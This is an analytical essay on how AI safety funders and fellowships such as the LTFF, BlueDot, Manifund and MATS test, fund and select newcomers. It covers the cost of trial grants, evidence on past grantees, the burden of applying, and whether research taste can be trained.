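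Giving small grants as a trial to people without a record makes sense only if the grants cost little compared with the funding that would follow, and if the funder can tell from the work who is good.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a funder gives $40,000 each to 20 people who each have a 10% chance of becoming a strong researcher. When the grants end, the funder reviews their work, and passes 70% of the strong people and wrongly passes 20% of the rest.

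1. On average, two of the 20 are strong, and the review passes 1.4 of them.
2. The other 18 are not, and the review passes 3.6 of them.
3. Five people therefore continue, and the chance that any one of them is strong is 1.4/5, or 28%.

The funder then funds those five for another two years at $125,000 a year, or $250,000 each. The table compares this with skipping the trial, and with two ways the trial could go wrong. In the third row, half the grants end before the funder can learn anything from the work, so it picks a quarter of those people at random.

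| | People who continue | Strong people among them | Chance that each is strong | Total cost per strong researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial, five applicants chosen at random | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | $2.5 million |
| Trial with the review described above | 5 | 1.4 | 28% | $1.5 million |
| Half the grants too short to judge | 5 | 0.95 | 19% | $2.2 million |
| Review no better than chance | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | $4.1 million |

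If the review is no better than chance, or every grant is too short to reveal anything, the funder has spent $800,000 and knows no more than when it started. Even a good review doesn't always justify a trial. If the second grant were less than about $89,000, it would be cheaper to skip the trial and give the second grant to people chosen at random. (This counts only what the funder learns. Any research or training that comes out of the trial is extra.)

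The size of the first grant matters as much as the accuracy of the review. If the trial cost $3,000 a person instead of $40,000, even the version in the third row would cost only $1.4 million per strong researcher. But $3,000 would pay for only a few weeks' work, which may reveal much less about a person than is assumed in that row.

The starting chance of 10% is also a guess. If it were 3%, the same review would raise it only to about 10%. A funder can't learn much from one batch, because even if every assumption were right, about 23% of batches would end with no strong researcher among those who continued.

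### Who makes these grants now

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made many grants of this kind. It was part of EA Funds, a group of charitable funds connected with effective altruism. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, totalling just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund gives several reasons for closing the fund. Other funders now make many grants in the same area, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited the lead, including some to individuals, were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund.

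The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched at the same time, supports much of the same work as the LTFF. It has a different name because it has a new full-time team, and the outgoing lead thought that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of its old managers. About a quarter of the LTFF's remaining money, roughly $0.9 million, goes to the new fund. The old managers are distributing the other $2.8 million or so to existing applicants and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons. On this new platform, started by Oliver Habryka, evaluators rank projects and funders choose whose rankings to follow. The platform can also fund individuals.

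The current terms below come from BlueDot's *Grants*, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* and Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. The last row gives the terms Manifund announced for 2025.

| Funder | Size of grant | Who can get one |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | People who want to run a project or event, or test an idea |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | People moving full time into AI safety or biosecurity |
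| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Individuals and organisations starting something new |
| Coefficient Giving | Not published | People at any career stage, for study, internships or a career change |
| Manifund | $5,000 to $50,000 | Early-stage projects that one of its chosen experts wants to fund |

BlueDot, a non-profit best known for its courses on AI safety, comes closest to funding in stages. Its 1,359 Rapid Grants average about $3,200 and its 84 Career Transition Grants about $63,000. The first 77 Rapid Grants averaged about $650. According to BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, most of these paid for computing to test models, train small ones or replicate safety research. Someone could do a replication with such a grant, then use the result to apply for a larger one.

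For its larger grants, described in *Career Transition Grants*, BlueDot asks for proof of recent action, such as research, writing or strong work in another field. Applicants need milestones and a plausible account of how their work could reduce catastrophic risk, but not a fixed career plan. During the grant they send weekly updates and meet with BlueDot staff to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan.

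Coefficient Giving accepts applications from any country at any time, and aims to answer within six weeks. It asks for a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and a transcript. One of its examples of a suitable applicant is a recent PhD, much like our physicist, who wants six months to study machine learning and work on interpretability projects. In May 2026 it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot, which it expected to do for several weeks, but it kept the final decision.

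Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more to spend on people and projects they find. Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo were regrantors in 2025, and Manifund is raising money for a 2026 round. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. A regrantor can act quickly on private knowledge of someone with no publications, but this helps only people the regrantor knows or notices.

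The Transformative AI Fund focuses less on newcomers than its predecessor's history suggests. It can pay for researchers' training, but EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few new organisations for them to join. EA Funds also expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little, and hopes a few great successes will make up for the rest.

A person with no record may still struggle to get the larger grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes fictionalised versions of applications that the fund only just accepted or rejected. One applicant, who had already published at major machine-learning conferences, asked for $60,000 for six months of independent research on deceptive AI. If applicants like that were borderline, the fund often gave grants to people it already had evidence about.

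### What became of past grantees

The most useful public evaluation is small and five years old. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed people and projects that the LTFF had funded in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the grants. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, then judged how the grant had gone compared with its aims.

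| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere puts the success rate at 30% to 40%. In the table, successful grants account for about 40% of the money but 48% of the grants. That share of grants would rise to 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes had succeeded.

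These figures aren't a success rate for newcomers. Only one of the grants was for building skills. One grant that did better than expected paid Robert Miles, who already had an audience, to make videos about alignment. Another kept a community centre in Moscow open. Sempere also found that people with experience of what they proposed to do did significantly better, which is discouraging for anyone funding people without it. But one person made every judgement after seeing the record, so some of that difference may arise only because experienced people are easier to find online.

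A web search can miss work that nobody published. Sempere followed up on some of the grants and found that a few of the people with no visible output had produced something. A search can also miss someone who moved into confidential work at an AI company, or who sensibly gave up after two months.

An evaluator who looks only for the promised project can also overlook what the person did instead. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the 327 grants that the LTFF paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. One, made in October 2022, gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 for six months to study how to stop AI systems hiding messages in representations that people think they can read. The next year, Cunningham replicated work on sparse autoencoders, which led to a heavily cited paper. Someone checking only for the original project might have marked the grant as a disappointment.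 It is still hard to say how much the grant contributed to the later success, since Cunningham also went through MATS.

The LTFF doesn't seem to have published a later evaluation of its grants for study. After the 2023 report, fund staff said that informal internal checks looked encouraging and that they planned to publish something specifically on these grants. In the fund's early years, its managers expected to review past grants mainly when the same people applied again. Those reviews serve a purpose, but they would mostly miss people who left the field, since those people don't reapply.

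Other funders have mostly published success stories. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its first example is $143,000 that helped start the research organisation Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That one grant could justify the whole programme if Timaeus's success depended on it, but another funder might have paid instead. One success also doesn't show how likely the next unknown applicant is to succeed.

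Coefficient Giving profiles four people whose careers it helped. One of them, Bryce Cai, planned to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety, but instead took an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which led to a permanent job. Cai estimates that the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. Saving a few months is a much smaller benefit than making a career possible, and profiles of successful people rarely show so clearly which of the two a grant did.

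Surveys share this problem. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% of 329 respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named a programme or organisation its team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. The survey only covered people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it would have missed those who took a grant and then went back to their old jobs. Those who stayed can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

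The LTFF's own records could support a better study. Late in 2022 the fund ran short of money and raised its bar. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The fund therefore probably turned down some applicants in winter whose ratings were similar to those of people it had supported in spring. Someone could look up where both groups are now. Other funding fell at the same time and public interest in AI rose sharply, which would complicate the comparison, but it would still be much more informative than another set of profiles.

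### Working alone

An independent grantee has no colleagues nearby to point out when an experiment can't work. Bergal and colleagues acknowledge that grants don't provide the office, health insurance and operational support that a job does. The fund manager who assessed Joseph Bloom's application in early 2023 thought research was generally more productive inside an organisation, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs as well. The jobs were very competitive, so the manager recommended $50,000 for six months of independent work in case none came through. Bloom was already a promising candidate, with a first result and a reference that placed them among the top three participants at ARENA.

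Isolation also makes the trial a worse test. A physicist working alone may lose two months to a mistake that a supervisor would have spotted in a day, and so look weak at the review when they would have looked strong in a fellowship. BlueDot's advice and introductions should help, but weekly contact with a funder isn't the same as research supervision. It is better to fund someone to work with a particular researcher, as the LTFF did in March 2023 when it gave Max Kaufmann $45,000 to work with Owain Evans and others for nine months.

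### Pressure for quick results

A grantee whose money runs out in June has good reason to pick a project that will look finished by May. That favours small, safe experiments over the long periods of thinking that Ngo values. Weekly updates could make this worse if grantees feel they need a result every week.

How much pressure a short grant puts on people to produce results depends on what the funder rewards. BlueDot's grant updates cover changes in the grantee's thinking as well as what they produced, and BlueDot expects plans to change. A reviewer can therefore count a grant as fully successful if the grantee spent three months on an idea, found a convincing reason why it fails and explained it well. But this only reduces the pressure if grantees believe it in advance, and their next application may go to a fellowship that prefers papers. Longer grants would also reduce the pressure, but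 the same budget would fund fewer of them. No funder seems to have tested how grant length affects the projects people choose.

### What a failed trial costs the grantee

In the worked example, 15 of the 20 people don't continue, and on average 0.6 of them would have become strong researchers. The LTFF often set stipends at about 70% of what someone could earn in industry, partly to put off people who only wanted easy money. At that rate, an engineer with a $120,000 salary would get $42,000 for six months instead of $60,000, and might return to a worse job. BlueDot doesn't allow people on its larger grants to have even a part-time job. Whether people can afford to live on short grants depends a lot on their savings and circumstances.

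Most of these people should leave with useful skills and a piece of work to show the next selector. Funders could also reduce the risk by starting with part-time grants. One of the LTFF's fictionalised cases is a $6,000 grant for a researcher who would keep a full-time industry job and do the research at weekends. At the least, a funder that expects to continue with only a quarter of its grantees should tell them so before they resign.

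### Paying for mentors instead

In June 2022 the LTFF gave MATS $316,000, about as much as eight grants of $40,000. The programme then had seven mentors and, as it does today, more qualified applicants than places. If good supervision is what turns newcomers into researchers, a funder might do better to spend all its money on programmes like MATS.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what supervision could be worth. Suppose the funder learns nothing from half the unmentored grants but learns something from every mentored one. It could then spend up to about $48,000 extra per person on mentoring without paying more for each strong researcher it finds. This figure counts only the value of better review, and a good mentor would presumably improve the research too. Nanda's paid trial phase combines funding with a mentor's review, since candidates work on projects with each other before a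 mentor decides who continues.

But money can't quickly produce more mentors like Nanda, who already have demanding jobs. While mentors remain scarce, a grant may be the only way to assess someone every stream rejected. A funder could also pay experienced researchers to spend two hours a month with each grantee, though this is far less mentorship than a fellowship provides. At $200 an hour, that would add $2,400 to a six-month grant of $40,000.

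## The cost of building a portfolio and who can bear it

A grant can pay a newcomer to build a record, but most people have to build one in their own time, before applying to any programme. SPAR advises technical applicants to complete the ARENA curriculum and do independent research, perhaps starting with a replication. It tells policy applicants to collect strong writing samples, for example by starting a blog. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that publishing work openly was among the letters' most common suggestions.

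Hiring managers in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) most often recommended BlueDot's courses, followed by fellowships such as Talos and MATS. Several thought one course or fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI, though not enough for technical research jobs.

### Hours before an offer

| Task | Applicant's hours |
|---|---|
| MATS form, summer 2026 | 1 to 2 |
| MATS form, winter 2027 | "A few", more for several tracks |
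| MATS coding assessment, winter 2027 | 3 to 5 |
| Nanda's research task | 12 to 20, plus up to 2 for the summary |
| SPAR project, three months part time | About 65 to 260 |
| Learning a subfield and reimplementing its basic algorithms | At least 200 |

The last figure comes from careers advice published in 2018, before coding agents made replications much faster.

Applying to several programmes takes more time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 60 hours applying to seven. The MATS application took 22 hours, including 13 on questions from individual streams, and did not lead to an offer. The application to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, took 3.5 hours and led to an offer. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours for MATS alone, by another applicant who had an unusually large number of interviews.

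Suppose our software engineer spends 200 hours on a replication, 130 on a SPAR project and 60 on applications. At 10 hours a week, the 390 hours would take nine months. Someone living on savings could work 30 hours a week and finish everything within the three months of the SPAR project. A parent with four free hours a week couldn't do the SPAR project at all, since it requires at least five hours a week, and would need 15 months for the replication and applications.

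The MATS application form is a small part of this work. In summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers. At one to two hours each, the forms took 2,200 to 4,400 hours in total, or 17 to 35 hours per offer. Rejected applicants spent 94% of those hours. The time per offer is still small compared with the roughly 480 hours that each fellow works in a 12-week programme.

Later tests can take applicants more time than the form. If MATS gave a four-hour coding assessment to 800 people, applicants would spend about 25 more hours in total for each offer made. Nanda's task takes 12 to 20 hours, so every 100 people who attempt it spend 1,200 to 2,000 hours in total, which adds 150 to 250 hours for each of the eight final places.

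### Whether an application is worth the time

One fellowship that expects to accept about 3.5% of its applicants worried that good people were ruling themselves out, so it published a simple calculator. It treats an application as a bet:

expected value = p(F + I − C) − hw + V

Here p is the chance of getting in, F is what the fellowship pays, I is the value of everything else it offers (such as contacts), and C is what the applicant would otherwise earn. The application takes h hours, each worth w to the applicant, and V is a £10 allowance for what they learn by applying.

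In one of the fellowship's examples, a student has a 2% chance of a place paying £7,500, values the other benefits at £8,000 and would otherwise earn £3,000. Applying takes four hours at £20 an hour. The bet is worth 0.02 × £12,500 − £80 + £10, or £180, so the student should apply. If the application took 22 hours, as yeedrag's did at MATS, the bet would lose £180. (That overstates the expected loss, because most rejected applicants are turned down before they have done all 22 hours.)

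A discouraged applicant replied that the calculation was incomplete. They were already making as many applications as they had energy for, so each new one replaced another application, not free time. They suspected that a few exceptional people have a good chance and everyone else has almost none, which would make the average rate misleading. Most programmes had sent no feedback, so the applicant learned little from being rejected, and repeated rejection was demotivating.

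The calculator's defender answered that applicants can allow for this by pricing their time higher. That works for the first and last points, but applicants who don't know which group they belong to can't enter a value for p. The fellowship also admits that its formula counts every pound equally, although after giving up £2,000 one person would save less and another would miss the rent.

### Who is put off

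Savings matter most because they give people time to build a portfolio. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports that many more people are now leaving university or well-paid jobs to retrain quickly for AI safety. People with dependants or debts can rarely take that risk.

Caring duties also make it hard to move. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Emily Marais hoped for opportunities that don't require relocating for months at a time. MATS has offered a 20-hour week to very promising applicants with other responsibilities, but still expected them to attend most organised events.

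Visas need not be a major obstacle, at least for people who get in. MATS says about half of its fellows are international, and it covers the cost of a J-1 visa. Someone can still lose a place because of visa delays. In *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* (2024), Impact Academy promised that fellows waiting for visas could work from shared offices elsewhere. Remote programmes avoid the problem but have to choose a time zone. Most events in Nanda's online phase have run from 5 to 8 p.m. in Britain, which is midnight or later in Singapore, though attendance was optional.

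Computing is probably the easiest cost to deal with, since small grants such as BlueDot's already cover it.

Applicants also need to know what selectors want, and people who have applied before may know more. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants in summer 2026 and 6.2% of first-timers. The figures don't support MATS's claim that most of this gap arose in the stages before mentors were involved. In the Empirical track, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach stream review, and once there they were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, despite almost the same average composite score (2.51 against 2.44).

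Repeat applicants may do better partly because they know the process. But people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again, and many will have improved since. Whatever the reason, people who can afford to apply again get another chance.

### Two different harms

Unpaid preparation can be unfair to the people it keeps out and can deprive the field of good researchers. One of these harms can be much larger than the other.

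Suppose 2,000 people would like one of 120 places, but the cost of preparing keeps away 800 who are as able as the rest. This is seriously unfair to those 800, who lose their chance for a reason unrelated to ability. The programme now takes the top 10% of 1,200 people instead of the top 6% of 2,000. If its scores correlate at 0.4 with ability, the average fellow's ability falls from 0.79 to 0.70 standard deviations above the typical applicant's, a drop too small for anyone to notice in one cohort.

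The field loses more if a few exceptional people do most of the important work, because 40% of those people never apply. It also loses more if places stay empty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

Addressing the two harms means helping different people. A programme that cares about fairness should start with the applicants who have the least money. One that mainly wants better research might gain more by helping an experienced engineer who has a large salary but also two children and no spare evenings.

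### Evidence from unpaid internships

The closest evidence on what happens when people have to work unpaid to start a career comes from research on internships. In *Access to and Returns from Unpaid Graduate Internships*, Holford (2017) matched English and Welsh graduates who were doing unpaid internships six months after their degrees with similar graduates who were doing something else. Three years later, the former interns earned about £3,500 a year less than those who had gone straight into paid work and £1,500 less than those who had continued studying, according to a summary by the research institute IZA. Graduates from better-off families had an advantage in getting internships and a smaller earnings penalty afterwards.

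*Access and Returns to Unpaid Graduate Work Experience* similarly found that unpaid work did not lead to better occupations three years later. Even when graduates are paired by background and motives, some may have taken unpaid work because employers had already judged them weaker, so the internships may not have caused the whole penalty.

Access to internships is also unequal in more recent British data. In the Sutton Trust's research, 55% of middle-class graduates had done an internship, compared with 36% of working-class graduates (BBC, *Unpaid internship access 'unfair' to working class, students say*). About one in five internships were unpaid (Holt-White and Cullinane, *Unpaid and Underpaid Internships*, 2025). Of those who had done unpaid work experience, 40% relied on their parents for money, up from 26% in 2018 (Legal Cheek, *Legal industry among worst offenders for unpaid internships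 study finds*, 2025).

In alignment, unpaid work may be a better investment, because programmes like SPAR provide a research project and a mentor. Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, and thinks the programmes were the main reason many of them did so. It has no comparison group, and the count can't include anyone who couldn't afford to take part.

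### Evidence from people entering AI safety

In the survey reported in *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel...*, 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 20 of whom were still hoping to get into the field, rated 15 career barriers out of 5. Money came ninth, at 2.24. A lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11), a lack of mentorship (3.03) and confusion about how much they needed to learn (2.72) scored higher. Money was a bigger barrier for people interested in governance (2.92) than for those in technical work (1.90), though these groups had only 13 and 21 members. The survey probably understates financial barriers, since people who had already given up for lack of money were unlikely to answer it.

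The pass rates below come from MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, which compares how men and women did in four cohorts. Passing means meeting the mentors' standard, though MATS had to approximate this for the first two cohorts.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Gender recorded | Women, where recorded | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 59% | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
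| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 58% | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 54% | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 62% | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.6 percentage points in women's favour to 2.4 in men's, so there is no sign of a large difference. But gender is missing for 41% of applicants, who may have passed at a different rate from the rest. MATS found its figures on race hard to interpret because the groups were small and many winter 2026 applicants had no race recorded.

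Even complete data of this kind would reveal little about how much time and money preparing takes. The comparison doesn't cover income or caring duties, and it includes only people who applied. The rising share of women could mean that MATS has become more accessible or that more women have become interested in AI safety. MATS could learn more by asking both applicants and people who started the form but never finished it how many hours they had spent preparing and whether they had a job at the time.

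### Whether long tasks are fairer than credentials

Anyone can attempt Nanda's task over two weekends, whereas a doctorate takes years. The task takes at most about a twentieth of the engineer's 390 hours of preparation. It is therefore fairer than requiring a doctorate, and it avoids much of the disadvantage that olympiad contestants from poorer countries face in getting into famous universities.

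Being allowed to attempt a 12-hour task is of little use to someone who doesn't have 12 free hours. The limit doesn't cover study beforehand, so someone with three free months can arrive much better prepared than someone with a full-time job. A long task improves access most when it replaces other requirements. If selectors also expect a blog, a replication and two well-known referees, the task adds 12 hours to the work of applying.

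### What programmes could do

Programmes could pay applicants for long tests. At $40 an hour, roughly what MATS pays its fellows, paying the 87 people who completed the megastream's five-hour take-home in summer 2026 would have cost $17,400, less than one fellow's $19,200 stipend. Paying 800 people for a four-hour coding assessment would cost $128,000, or nearly seven stipends. Paying only in the later stages therefore makes sense, and it would also give people less reason to submit AI-written work for the money. Nanda already pays people in the five-week trial, though not for the first task.

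A short first stage costs a programme almost nothing to run, but gives it less evidence about each applicant. If selectors respond by relying on degrees, the applicants who benefit from the time saved will end up worse off. ERA's process is a reasonable compromise. One applicant, yeedrag, completed a two-hour form, then had 30 seconds to think about a question before recording a five-minute answer. ERA asked only applicants who had passed the first round for references. MATS shortened its form for summer 2026, then added a reasoning test for winter 2027.

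Shared applications could save more time, since most programmes ask similar questions. Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, accepts the coding score and references from a MATS application, which saved yeedrag two of the 17.5 hours that Astra required. MATS lets people who applied earlier in 2026 pre-fill their forms. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database where programmes can share information about applicants who consent, and hopes it will eventually support a single application to several research programmes.

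One mistake in a shared profile could follow an applicant to every programme that uses it. If two programmes each have a 30% chance of recognising a good applicant and judge independently, the applicant has a 51% chance of getting through at least one. If both use the same score, the chance could be as low as 30%. Programmes should therefore share forms, references and test answers, but grade them separately. Kairos says candidates will be able to opt out and to see everything on their profiles, which would at least let them notice errors.

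Feedback helps rejected applicants avoid wasting more time. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that the training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who nearly got in or are overqualified. MATS sent one applicant who reached the third stage detailed comments, largely written by a language model, on their work test. Templates take little staff time once someone has written them. Spending ten minutes on each of the 678 people who reached stream review at MATS without getting an offer would take staff 113 hours. Comments from a model would take less time but might mislead applicants, and no programme seems to have tested whether feedback improves the next application.

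Paid part-time training would do the most for people who can't leave a job or their family. SPAR is remote and part time, but yeedrag lists it as unpaid. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in the current round. Paying 500 of them $20 an hour for 130 hours would cost $1.3 million, or $2.6 million a year for two rounds. That is about a tenth of Kairos's budget, since it recently raised $50 million for two years. Paying only the fifth of participants with the greatest need would cost $520,000 a year. Applications to SPAR have risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and pay would attract more, so Kairos could offer the money after admission, to people who say they couldn't otherwise take part.

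## Whether research taste shows before it is trained

A test of research taste is worth an applicant's time only if their current judgement helps predict their later judgement. Most newcomers have made very few research decisions, so a bad choice of experiment may reflect a lasting weakness or just a lack of practice.

### Three ways taste could develop

Novices who choose better experiments than their peers may still do so five years later. People may instead differ mainly in how fast they learn, or early differences may fade once everyone has had good supervision.

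On a hypothetical test of research taste marked out of 100, the software engineer from the earlier examples scores 40 and the philosophy graduate scores 60 before doing any supervised research. The table gives invented scores after a year with good mentors.

| How taste develops | Engineer after a year | Graduate after a year | What a selector should test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep their order | 60 | 80 | Present judgement |
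| People learn at different speeds | 85 | 70 | Response to feedback |
| Supervision evens people out | 78 | 80 | Basic skill and motivation |

If training doesn't change how candidates rank in research taste, the selector can choose whoever does best on a single test like the one MATS uses. If some candidates learn faster than others, that test can pick the wrong person, and the selector needs to see how each candidate uses criticism. If supervision brings candidates to about the same level, the selector should check that they have the basic skills and want to do the work, then put the remaining effort into finding good mentors.

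Whether research taste shows before training may depend on the kind of judgement. A researcher can find out within days that an experiment was badly designed, but may need months to find out that the problem wasn't worth choosing. One programme could therefore be enough for fellows to become similar in how they design experiments, while they continue to differ widely for years in how they choose problems.

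### Nanda's account

Neel Nanda thinks people largely learn research taste, though talent plays an important role. Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which performs badly at first and needs many varied examples to improve. Researchers get few examples of the larger decisions, such as which problem to work on. Someone who chooses a new problem every three months makes only eight such choices in two years.

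A mentor can supply examples much faster. Nanda advises newcomers to predict their mentor's answer before asking a question and, if the prediction was wrong, to find out why. Until their own judgement improves, newcomers can rely on the mentor's. The mentor suggests the problem, helps decide which experiments come first, and presses the newcomer to drop a direction that isn't working. Nanda tells newcomers not to worry at first about the quality of their own ideas.

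One researcher interviewed Nanda, Lauro Langosco and others about research skill, then worked under Owain Evans at MATS. This researcher estimated that mentors give feedback about 7,000 times as fast as experiments do, because a big experiment can take a month while a mentor can discuss ten ideas in an hour. That figure counts every hour of the month, and counting only working hours reduces it to about 1,600.

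Mentors' opinions are also less reliable than experiments. When Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to compare AI-written proposals, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. A newcomer who learns to predict one mentor's opinions may be learning that mentor's preferences rather than what works.

The same researcher explains why small differences in judgement matter. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time will get through a four-step proof in 41% of attempts, compared with 13% for someone who picks the right move 60% of the time.

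Nanda's comparison with a neural network is compatible with every row of the table. People may start at different levels, learn different amounts from each example, or reach similar levels after enough examples. Nanda also warns that taste often transfers badly from other fields and can bring unhelpful habits, so an experienced physicist might do worse on a first test than their eventual ability would suggest. Confidence isn't a good guide either, because in Nanda's experience people feel sure of their ideas long before their intuitions are reliable.

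### What other mentors say

In the dispute over cohort quality, Kidd said that many technical mentors think people can often learn taste on the job, and Habryka accepted this. But Habryka was very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk. Habryka also thought that many mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what matters most for the field. If so, a fellow could learn from such a mentor how to choose excellent experiments without learning which problems are worth working on.

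*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* reports on interviews with seven MATS mentors about the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts. The mentors valued perseverance, resourcefulness, concrete ideas about AI safety, machine-learning expertise and clear communication. Their most promising fellows stayed curious when early directions failed and found people who could help when they got stuck. The interviewer listened for phrases like "better research taste" but rarely heard them.

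Commenters disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that mentors may feel uncomfortable saying that the best fellows were the smarter ones. Another, who had supervised machine-learning researchers for about eight years, thought most of the listed qualities mattered much more than raw intelligence. Assuming every candidate could do well in a technical degree, this supervisor would nearly always choose someone at the 90th percentile on two or three of these qualities over someone with world-class olympiad results who was no higher than the 70th percentile on them.

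Mentors may also have said little about taste because they were supplying it themselves. If a mentor makes most of the difficult choices for ten weeks, fellows with good and poor judgement may produce similar work, and the mentor will mainly notice who keeps going. A selector would learn little from that about how those fellows would do alone.

Perseverance and a willingness to ask for help may also help people learn taste faster by giving them more examples to learn from. A selector who tests for these qualities could be choosing fast learners without measuring taste. These qualities can also change. One researcher in the comments estimated that they had become about two standard deviations more relentless in a year.

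### Fellows' ratings of their own taste

MATS came closest to a before-and-after measurement in winter 2023–24, when it asked fellows at the start and end of the programme how well they could adjust the direction of their research independently. A rating of 1 meant they needed a lot of guidance, 5 meant they noticed when they were stuck but didn't necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant they usually found good directions alone. The average rating rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill and 1.93 for knowledge of the field.

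This is weak evidence that the programme improved taste. Fellows judged themselves, and people who have just spent ten weeks on research may expect to have improved. MATS had no comparison group, and 24% of fellows said they would otherwise have been doing alignment research on their own, which might also have improved their taste.

An average gain also can't distinguish the three hypotheses. To distinguish them, MATS would need to publish whether the lowest-rated fellows gained most and whether the fellows' ranking changed. Mentors also rated their fellows' taste halfway through, at an average of 7.2 out of 10, but MATS's current evaluation form has no separate score for taste. MATS could easily improve the form by restoring that score and asking for it at both the start and the end.

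### Applicants who try again

People who apply to MATS a second time have had at least a few months to improve, and much of their advantage over first-timers appears when mentors choose. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, Empirical streams in summer 2026 ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers who reached them. The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 17 percentage points.

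Knowing the form should help people mainly with the written application, and so with their composite score. But the two groups had almost equal composite scores by the time they reached the streams, so mentors must have preferred the returning applicants for some other reason. Those applicants may have developed better judgement, chosen more suitable streams, or already known the mentor.

The returning applicants may also have been strong from the start, if those who nearly got in are the most likely to reapply. MATS can't tell from its application form, which records only whether someone has applied before, but it could match names to old applications and compare each person's two sets of scores.

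The winter 2027 round may provide better data. Most people who took the research-taste test in summer 2026 didn't get in. Those who applied again to the Empirical track for winter 2027 may have taken another taste assessment, about half a year later. Some will have spent the time in a mentored programme such as SPAR and others working alone, so MATS could compare how much each group improved. The comparison would be imperfect, since mentors may have picked the faster learners and the two tests may differ in difficulty.

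### Mentors and their students in science

Studies of scientific careers have trouble separating the effect of mentoring from selection, because successful mentors tend to have successful students, but able students also seek out successful mentors. Malmgren (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, found that mathematicians whose mentors had trained few people went on to train 37% more students than expected. The number of students someone trains doesn't measure research quality, though, and Malmgren noted that nobody had fully tested the "rising star" hypothesis that mentors choose people who already look promising.

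Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, made the most ambitious attempt to separate selection from training. They used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. Their method had three steps:

1. They grouped mentors who looked alike on 11 characteristics, including field, publications, citations, university rank and number of students.
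2. In each group, they identified a mentor who later won a scientific prize.
3. They compared that mentor's students, counting only those who graduated before the prize, with the students of the other mentors in the group.

If students choose mentors by reputation, mentors with equal reputations should attract equally able students. If one of those mentors later wins a prize, any later difference between that mentor's students and the others would come from something the prizewinner taught them.

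The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes. After further adjustments, their odds of winning a prize were 2.1 times as high (95% interval 1.5 to 2.9), and their odds of election to the US National Academy of Sciences were 1.4 times as high (1.0 to 2.0). Some of the adjustments are questionable. For instance, the model controls for the student's own citations, which good mentoring may have increased.

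The design works only if nobody could tell in advance who would win the prize. But students and mentors learn things about each other that don't appear on a CV. A student with good taste may notice in one conversation that a mentor asks unusually good questions, and the mentor may notice the same about the student.

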